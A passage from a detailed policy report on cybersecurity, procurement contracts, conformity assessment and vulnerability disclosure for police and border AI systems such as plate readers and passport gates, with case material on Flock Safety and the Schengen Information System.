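Sopra Steria did not address the detailed allegations, but said in a statement that it had followed the legal, regulatory and contractual frameworks. Engadget's *The EU's border security software is reportedly full of holes* reports that eu-LISA replied that all its systems "undergo continuous risk assessments, regular vulnerability scans, and security testing". Even if that is true, scans only find flaws, and the main complaint was about slow repairs. According to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*, the auditor also criticised eu-LISA for not telling its management board about the gaps.

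There is no evidence that anyone stole data from SIS, as the Commission repeated in Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025). The system's isolated network probably helped. But the auditor warned about plans to link SIS to the Entry/Exit System, which is connected to the internet, and eu-LISA now plans to connect SIS to the shared components of the EU border databases in 2027. In its report for 2025, the agency says it has carried out 98% of audit recommendations overall, though this figure doesn't show whether the remaining 2% includes the administrator accounts. It also says it has started security reviews of its main suppliers. Its board still stressed the need to implement the data protection supervisor's recommendations on time.

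A buyer can write a stronger contract than this one seems to have been. The deadline for patching a flaw should run from the flaw's publication, because otherwise a supplier that is slow to produce its own patch would never be late. Each month the supplier should list every open flaw and its age, and report any overdue ones to the buyer's board. If each overdue serious flaw cut the monthly fee by 5%, Sopra Steria would have lost at least €25,950 per flaw each month, and would have had little reason to argue over €19,000. Administrator accounts should expire every three months unless someone outside the technical team renews them.

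### Replaceable cryptography

Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in a useful time. If somebody finds a faster way to solve one, every device that relies on it becomes weaker at once, even if its owner has kept it patched. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the remedy as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping operations running.

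In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview broke two test keys of HAWK, a candidate for a new American signature standard, within hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that no working system was affected. But a camera maker that had already built HAWK permanently into its chips would have had to replace the chips.

On November 30, 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed a new attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. An Anthropic model had found the attack. The panel concluded that it didn't break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods.

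On December 2, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) agreed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

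The NSA told those who own, operate or supply national security systems to list everything that depends on cryptography and speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) links this advice to a January 1, 2027 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for those systems. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre referred organisations to its existing timetable, which asks them to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, convert the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035.

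*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warnings that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and may be able to read them later. The NSA's advice doesn't bind ordinary police forces, but these warnings matter to them too. If a city deletes plate readings after seven days, a foreign intelligence service that took a copy from the network still has it, and fingerprints or a protected witness's address may still be valuable in twenty years.

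The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. In a camera with secure boot, the weak point could be the first program that runs, because nobody can change how it checks signatures. A buyer who expects to keep a camera for ten years should ask for a chip that already supports a post-quantum signature and, ideally, a second method based on different mathematics.

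In the acceptance test, the supplier remotely changes the encryption and signing methods on ten cameras, which must keep reading plates. The supplier must then show that it could convert the whole network within a set period, such as 30 days. Even a successful change has drawbacks, because post-quantum keys and signatures are generally larger and older processors may struggle with them.

### How much downtime is acceptable

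Before setting an availability target, the buyer has to decide the minimum service it needs, what staff would do during an outage and how soon the system must be working again. The recovery times below are suggestions.

| System | Minimum service | Manual fallback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate readers | Alerts for vehicles linked to violent crime, from a list stored in patrol cars | The control room reads out the most urgent plates by radio | 4 hours |
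| Passport gates | Someone checks every traveller's face, document and watchlist status | Officers at desks use a local copy of the watchlist | 1 hour |
| Case-file assistant | None | Detectives read the file | 5 days |

A manual fallback needs enough officers. At the example airport with 50,000 travellers a day, 10,000 may arrive in the busiest hour. If an officer takes one minute per traveller, 60 officers can check 3,600 of them in that hour, leaving 6,400 in the queue. An agency that can't find more officers quickly has to plan where those travellers will wait, or ask airlines to hold passengers on board.

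eu-LISA reports that the EU's Entry/Exit System, which started on October 12, 2025, was available 98.13% of the time that year, compared with 99.92% for SIS. If the first figure covers the 81 days from the launch to the end of December, the central system was down for about 36 hours. The agency describes the interruptions to its systems as short-term. Thirty-six one-hour outages would give the same percentage as a single 36-hour outage, but border posts would need different plans for each. A contract should therefore limit the longest single outage as well as the yearly total.

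Under the law behind the Entry/Exit System, border posts store their records in the national connection point if the central system fails, or on local equipment if the connection point is also down, and upload them later. If neither works, officers write down the traveller's details without biometrics and stamp the passport. This keeps the queue moving, but officers at a post that has lost its connection can't discover that a traveller is already registered under another name.

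Several suppliers can keep their promises and still leave the police without alerts for days. Imagine that a camera's network link is available 99.5% of the time, and that the plate-reading service and the watchlist service are each available 99.9% of the time. An alert needs all of them. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is

0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%, which means about 61 hours of downtime a year. The link alone accounts for about 44 of those hours. Adding a second, equally reliable link would cut the total to about 18 hours, while improving the watchlist service to 99.99% would save only about eight. The second link has to be truly separate, because a digger can cut two cables in the same trench. The buyer should set one target for the whole chain, make one supplier responsible for it and state whether planned maintenance counts. eu-LISA attributes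 all of SIS's downtime in 2025 to maintenance, but a border guard who can't run a search is no better off for knowing that.

Cameras also fail because people attack them. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) cites local news reports of vandalism of Flock Safety cameras in at least 36 American states. People have stolen them, sawn them down, painted them, driven into them and shot at them. In Crystal, Minnesota, a man blocks one a few times a week, without damaging it, by holding up a sign on a roof rake. The number of states doesn't show what share of the cameras stopped working.

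If vandals disable 15 of a city's 300 cameras in a year, the city loses 45 camera-days when each repair takes three days and 450 when each takes thirty. Even the larger number is only 0.4% of the yearly total, but vandals might choose the five cameras that cover one bridge. The city should therefore measure how long each important route goes without a working camera, not just the citywide average, and keep enough spares to replace a cluster. A blocked lens should trigger a maintenance alert, and someone should look at the picture before sending a patrol, because the obstruction may only be a person holding a sign.

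### Reporting an incident

In the EU, one break-in can set off several reporting deadlines, which fall on different organisations.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in critical sectors, but not police | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident |
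| AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Police | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours where feasible |

All of these reporting duties apply now except the AI Act's, which covers only high-risk systems and so will in practice begin in December 2027 at the earliest for police and border uses. It also covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines as those that lead to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty may therefore not apply when an intruder copies a face-recognition model without hurting anybody, though it might apply to a wrongful arrest after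 a false match.

Each organisation's deadlines run from when it learns of the problem. If a manufacturer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its plate readers to copy a city's data, it must send the early warning to the national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the fuller notification by Thursday. If it tells the police only on Wednesday, their 72 hours end on Saturday, five days after the discovery. The law requires manufacturers to inform affected users but sets no deadline in hours, so the contract should set one. Four hours would be reasonable for a first phone call, even if the supplier knows very little by then.

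ETSI's standard also requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident response plan and a recovery plan. A useful exercise starts at night, with the main contact on holiday and email down, and tests whether staff can find the right phone numbers and preserve the logs before anyone wipes the affected devices.

### Retiring devices, data and models

At least 100 American cities have switched off their plate readers or cancelled contracts with Flock Safety or similar companies, according to DeFlock, a campaign group whose figures Anderson cites. Retired cameras can still contain images, passwords and models, and some may be sold second-hand, as the devices that Jon Gaines examined were.

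ETSI requires whoever retires a system to involve the data custodians and securely delete the data and configuration details. It doesn't explain how, so the contract needs to set out a procedure. Before deleting anything, staff should copy any evidence that courts still need. They should also copy the search logs, because an investigation into misuse may begin years after the cameras come down. They should then revoke each device's credentials and cancel its SIM card, so that a camera lost in transit can't connect to the network.

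Flash memory can keep old copies of files in areas that ordinary software can't reach, so deleting a camera's files is not enough to erase its data. If the camera encrypted everything, destroying the key makes all the copies unreadable. Where part of the storage was unencrypted, as in the Flock Safety camera that hackers took apart in September, physically destroying the memory chips is safer. A city that wants to resell its cameras can have a tester try to recover data from 60 of them. If the tester recovers nothing from all 60, the city can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the others still hold readable data.

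Copies of watchlists also exist in patrol cars, backups, test systems and the files of agencies that received exports. The supplier and each of these agencies should list their copies and confirm in writing when they have deleted them. Backups may take a few more weeks to expire, which is acceptable if nobody can restore them for another purpose in the meantime.

Deleting a city's photographs doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, and ETSI warns of model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs. If the supplier trained a model only for that city, it can delete the model. If it used the city's images to improve a product that it sells to everyone, it is unlikely to retrain that product just because one customer leaves. Before signing the contract, the city has to either forbid the supplier to train on its images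 or require the supplier to train only a separate copy of the model and delete that copy when the contract ends.

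## Judging whether a system meets the requirements

A buyer may have a test report, several certificates and a folder of policies for a plate reader and still not know whether it is good enough to accept. The draft standard prEN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets its specified requirements. Validation means also confirming that those requirements suit the intended purpose. If police buy a camera to find stolen cars at night, but the contract only requires it to read 95% of plates in daylight, a camera that does so passes verification but fails validation, because whoever wrote the contract set the wrong requirement.

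### From a requirement to a verdict

A security test needs a way to generate attacks, a rule for deciding whether each one succeeded, and a rule for when to stop. *Certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from the Cypriot research centre KIOS, takes these three elements from an ETSI report on testing AI. A supplier's test report can describe the attacks at length but leave out both rules. Without a stopping rule, a tester can stop as soon as the results look good.

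Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers tests for poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of a model or algorithm. It also covers red-team exercises, in which testers act like real attackers and may combine methods. For evasion, it has separate subclauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing the test and deciding how much the attacker is assumed to know.

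Clause 12 requires the provider to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and the instructions for use. An auditor can trace a single weakness through these documents. If certain marks make a plate reader confuse B with 8, the file should show who could exploit this, how much harm it would do, what the provider did about it and how the fix performed. The instructions should then include a step for officers to check the photograph. A threat without a matching test is itself a finding, which the auditor can identify from the documents alone.

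The draft standard is unlikely to set the pass mark. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but the subclause on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings. That leaves no room for separate error limits for plate readers, face searches and language models. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose and that the provider defined before testing. So the provider sets the first pass mark, but a buyer can demand a stricter one in the contract, and a regulator can later find the provider's choice inadequate.

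The draft also has a subclause on the events that trigger testing during a system's life. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft restates the definition of this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. A supplier that describes its quarterly retraining in the first assessment might therefore retrain for years without a new one. A contract can prevent this by requiring a retest after any retraining, new camera model, changed match threshold or published attack on a similar product. The tester need only repeat the relevant tests. For example, a new lens calls for another evasion test, but not another check for poisoned training data.

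ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, requires developers to test before release and operators to test again before deployment, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a guide from HackerOne, which sells security testing. The operator's test matters because the developer has never seen the city's roads, camera angles or watchlist. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a site that carries British government announcements. An assessor can already turn each "shall" in the baseline into a question and decide what evidence would answer it. For the duty to test before deployment, the evidence might be a dated report on the exact version delivered. Because the baseline covers every kind of AI system, a buyer shouldn't expect either document to set a pass mark for plate readers.

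The table shows how an auditor might judge a hypothetical supplier's evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every administrative page needs a login | A company policy that says so | Not shown, because nobody tried the pages |
| The system never reports the attacker's chosen number in 300 passes per condition | None in daylight, none at dusk, two at night | Fail, although the overall rate is only 0.2% |
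| The camera refuses altered software | Independent test of the newest model | Pass for that model, not shown for older ones |
| The supplier fixes serious flaws within 14 days | Dated list of 20 flaws, 19 of them fixed on time | Fail, with the penalty in the contract |

A requirement marked "not shown" should block acceptance just as one marked "fail" does. Otherwise, a supplier could do better by skipping a test than by running it. The auditor also shouldn't average results across requirements, because a perfect score for the login page doesn't help a driver whom police stop because of a false match. The buyer can still accept a system with a known failure if it needs the system urgently, but somebody senior should sign for that decision and give it an expiry date.

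### Who assesses police and border systems in the EU

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. For most police and border uses, such as tools that evaluate evidence or assess the risk a traveller poses, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the product. The *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, includes a self-assessment questionnaire that buyers could ask providers to complete. This would show buyers what the provider has considered, but wouldn't establish that the answers are correct.

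A stricter rule applies to biometric systems such as face searches. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or official specifications that the European Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system. If the EU has not cited the necessary standards by December 2027, the provider of a new face-search product will need an outside assessment.

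A provider can normally choose a certification company to assess its system. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the assessor is instead the market surveillance authority, which enforces the EU AI Act. For these uses, that authority must be the national data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor assesses systems for EU agencies. The assessor examines the quality management and technical documentation, can obtain the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Certificates for these systems last at most four years.

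This arrangement keeps the decision away from companies that compete to be hired by the supplier. Data protection authorities can also find serious technical problems, as the European Data Protection Supervisor's audit of the Schengen Information System showed. But testing a face matcher against masks and poisoned data takes different skills from auditing a database, and many of these authorities would have to hire or borrow people who have them. The authority would later have to supervise a product it had approved, and might be slow to admit it had missed something.

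In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, the authority can allow a system to be used before the assessment is complete. In an urgent, duly justified situation, police can start using a system without permission, provided they request permission without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

Providers and public authorities register police and border systems in a secure section of the EU's database. Only the Commission and the designated national authorities can read that section, and its entries leave out the certificate and its expiry date. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is unregistered, but a police force apparently can't look up the entry. The force should ask the supplier for the certificate and for written confirmation of registration.

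The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. A regulator that received information about a police or border system in confidence must consult the authority that supplied it and the deployer before disclosing it, if disclosure would endanger public or national security. The information regulators exchange excludes sensitive operational data. These precautions are sensible, but because of them a force in one country may never learn that testers in another defeated the same product. A contract can require the supplier to disclose every failed or withdrawn assessment, wherever it took place.

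Software that only reads number plates, and gates that match travellers to their own passports, probably fall outside this procedure because they are not high-risk. The buyer's acceptance test may be the only test they undergo.

### The 2026 test of Flock Safety

In a penetration test, a company pays skilled hackers to break into its systems and explain how they did it. The American security firm Bishop Fox tested Flock Safety's products between January 12 and March 27, 2026. The test covered plate readers, steerable cameras, gunshot detectors, edge computers, four software products, the phone apps, the cloud servers and all of Flock's source code. Access to the code let the testers look for flaws that the researchers who bought second-hand devices could not have seen. However, eleven weeks is not long to test all of this, and Flock hasn't published the size of the team.

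In a September post, Castaldo reported 36 issues, of which 24 were "fixed and independently confirmed". The post's breakdown by severity doesn't add up to either number.

| Severity | Found | Described as fully fixed | Described as independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 16 | 13 | Not stated for these 13 |
| Low | 3 | 3 | Not stated |
| Sum of the rows | 28 | 25 | 9 |
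| Total in the announcement | 36 | Not stated | 24 |

The missing eight could include something a buyer would want to know about, or they could be observations too minor to rate, which testers often add. Flock Safety may also have fixed one issue that Bishop Fox had yet to confirm. If both guesses are right, 15 of the 16 medium and low fixes would have independent confirmation.

Flock Safety had partly fixed two of the three remaining medium issues. Castaldo writes that an outside attacker couldn't exploit either without first getting inside the company's environment, but this is less reassuring to a police force worried about bribed employees and stolen accounts. The third issue is the unsupported Android version on first-generation plate readers.

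Customers can download the full report and a second one on the retest. A city still choosing a supplier should ask for both before it signs, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and look for answers to these questions:

- What are the eight issues without a published severity, and are any of them still open?
- Who assigned the severities, and did the company persuade the testers to lower any?
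- How many days did each critical flaw stay open after the testers found it?
- Did the retest only repeat the original attack, or did the testers also look for a way around the fix?
- Which versions of the cameras and software did they examine?
- Did they try to deceive or poison the AI models?

The last question is the most important for an AI system. The published scope lists hardware, software and code, but doesn't mention printed patterns, poisoned training data or planted instructions. If the full report contains no tests for these attacks, it is evidence only of conventional security, and a plate reader could pass every test in it and still misread a plate with a patterned rim.

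Even the full report can't show whether the fixes have reached a particular city. Flock Safety installs most of them centrally, but the camera that hackers stole in September ran software built in June 2025, seven months before the test began. The company may have updated other cameras first, or released the fix after the theft. To find out, a city can check the software version on 60 of its cameras, chosen at random. If all 60 have the fix, the city can be fairly confident that at least 95% of its network does.

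A good fix also deals with the cause. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again. Putting a login on the Condor cameras' diagnostic pages repaired only those pages. Corrective action would include finding out why the designers relied on the mobile network alone and then looking for the same mistake in every other product.

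### The company and its critics

Castaldo (2026), in *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, explains that Flock Safety gives only vetted firms deep access to its systems because a careless tester could disrupt a live investigation or expose evidence. The company therefore requires recognised qualifications, insurance, fingerprint-based background checks, a standard method and a confidentiality agreement. Castaldo contrasts a systematic assessment with a search for a single exploitable flaw, and argues that Bishop Fox has no incentive to test leniently because its reputation depends on rigour.

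Most of Flock Safety's conditions are reasonable for anyone who will handle police data, and a test that reports two critical flaws doesn't seem designed to hide problems. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and outsiders who met none of the conditions found the exposed Condor cameras.

Whether Bishop Fox counts as independent depends on the definition. CEN-CENELEC's draft treats an audit as internal even if an outside firm carries it out on the company's behalf. The testers were outsiders, but they worked under a contract with the company they were testing. *Trust Me, Bro*, Van Pelt's hostile review of an earlier post by Castaldo, alleges a closer tie, that someone who co-founded an industry group with Castaldo sits on Bishop Fox's board. Even if true, this wouldn't show that the testers held back, but it is a good reason to ask for a declaration of interests, and for large customers to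 choose and pay a tester themselves.

Van Pelt also complains that the company gave no CVE numbers for its fixes, no copies of warnings to customers and no explanation of why it rated the outsiders' findings as low severity. The September post, which came later, gives severities but still no CVE numbers or dates. The evidence on customer warnings is mixed. Van Pelt writes that the company disclosed nothing until November 2025, but it had issued a public alert about the first few flaws that May. That alert was a web page, which customers could easily miss, and Iowa's Department of Public Safety, a customer, confirmed that it had received no notification. A contract should require the supplier to notify a named person at each customer.

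### Vague words and justified exceptions

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, and a supplier and a regulator may disagree about that word for years. A single numerical threshold would still be worse, because a mistake that sends a parking fine to the wrong address does much less harm than one that sends armed police there. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching requirements, including cybersecurity, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

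A buyer can work out a threshold from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose armed officers respond to 200 plate alerts a year, and a check of the photograph catches 95% of misreads before anyone sets off. The city council decides that it will tolerate at most one wrongful armed stop every two years, or 0.5 a year. The largest acceptable number of misread alerts is

0.5 / 0.05 = 10 a year

so no more than 5% of those 200 alerts may be misreads. If 71% were misreads, as in Roseville's records, the same check would let through about seven wrongful armed stops a year. People can argue with the council's choice, but at least they can see it, and an auditor can test against it.

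Until courts rule on some cases, two providers can still defend very different thresholds as appropriate. The objection is therefore valid against the law alone, but much weaker against a contract that sets numerical thresholds.

CEN-CENELEC's draft also lets providers use alternatives to techniques that aren't reasonably attainable, if they can justify them. A supplier could abuse this to avoid anything expensive, but the flexibility is useful because defences against evasion change quickly. A standard that prescribed one of today's methods might force suppliers to keep using it after attackers had learned to beat it.

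A buyer can accept a different method as long as the result is no worse. If a supplier compares several pictures instead of training its plate reader on patterned rims, the tester should still run the same 300 passes and apply the same limit. The justification should also describe the remaining weakness and expire after a year, because a technique that was impractical in 2026 may be feasible by 2028.

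### Whether compliance makes systems safer

Every certificate applies to the particular thing that the assessor examined. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of a European technical report on conformity assessment, mentions products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people. Buyers can easily mistake one for another. Flock Safety's certificates include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which van Pelt points out cover a company's controls and procedures and are not a search for flaws in its software. These certificates can be useful evidence that somebody reviews access rights or keeps backups, but they can't show that a camera on a pole is secure against thieves.

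Written commitments can also fail when nobody enforces them, as Sopra Steria's slow repairs to the Schengen Information System showed. By contrast, Flock Safety added secure boot to its older plate readers to fix one of the problems Bishop Fox found. In both cases, the useful information came from people who examined the actual system.

These two examples aren't enough to show whether compliance reduces break-ins. EN 304 223 is only a year old and Article 15 doesn't apply yet, so there is little experience to compare. Even later, certified suppliers might have fewer break-ins only because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. A better study would give the same testers the same number of days to attack certified and uncertified cameras, without telling them which were which.

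The idea of compulsory AI security checks predates all of these standards. Marcus Comiter's 2019 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, proposed "AI security compliance" programmes, partly modelled on the security rules for businesses that handle payment cards. An organisation would first consider whether AI suited the task, given how easily someone could attack it and how much damage would follow. It would then secure the system and prepare for attacks. Comiter wanted compliance to be mandatory for government uses of AI, including policing, and for high-risk private uses.

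The EU has come closest to adopting the proposal, though its rules for police and border systems won't apply until December 2027. The UK government's code is voluntary, and the United States has no general federal requirement of this kind for local police. Comiter's opening question, whether to use AI at all, has had the least influence. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to manage the risks of their products, but a provider has little reason to conclude that its customer would be safer having a person do the work, so the police force has to ask that question itself before it invites bids.

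Outside assessment is becoming easier to buy. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that the British standards body launched schemes in October covering high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. The quality of such services is also a concern, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses ways to improve it in Britain. A buyer can judge an assessor partly by asking how many products it has failed.

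### Publishing flaws

Police forces and suppliers argue that publishing a flaw helps criminals exploit it. This is true until a fix reaches the cameras, especially now that AI helps attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack. But customers can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about, and suppliers have less reason to fix flaws quickly if they stay secret.

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports the flaw privately, the supplier gets a fixed time to repair it, and the details are then published. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and to publish information about the flaws they have fixed. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.

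Flock Safety has a disclosure programme, and Castaldo invites researchers to use it. Benn Jordan did not report the exposed Condor cameras to the company before releasing his video. Van Pelt defends this decision, arguing that Flock Safety had left the flaws Jon Gaines reported unfixed for months. Anyone with the right search engine could already find the cameras, so silence would not have protected anyone for long. Still, a day or two's notice would have done the public little harm and given the company a chance to close the pages before the video came out.

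Weaknesses in a model need slightly different treatment because there may be no quick fix. If a tester finds a printed pattern that makes a plate reader report whatever number an attacker chooses, the supplier may need months to retrain the model. The tester could publish the success rate, the conditions and the affected versions but withhold the pattern. Police would then know to check photographs more carefully, and a thief would still have to design his own pattern.

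Researchers also need legal protection, since a channel for reporting flaws doesn't give anyone permission to look for them. Micah Lee, for instance, could not legally try the key from the stolen camera on Flock Safety's servers. A city could require its supplier to lend researchers a camera and a test server with no records of real journeys, and to promise not to sue anyone who follows written rules. The rules would forbid taking cameras off poles or copying personal data, and would let researchers publish after 90 days even if the supplier hadn't fixed the flaw.
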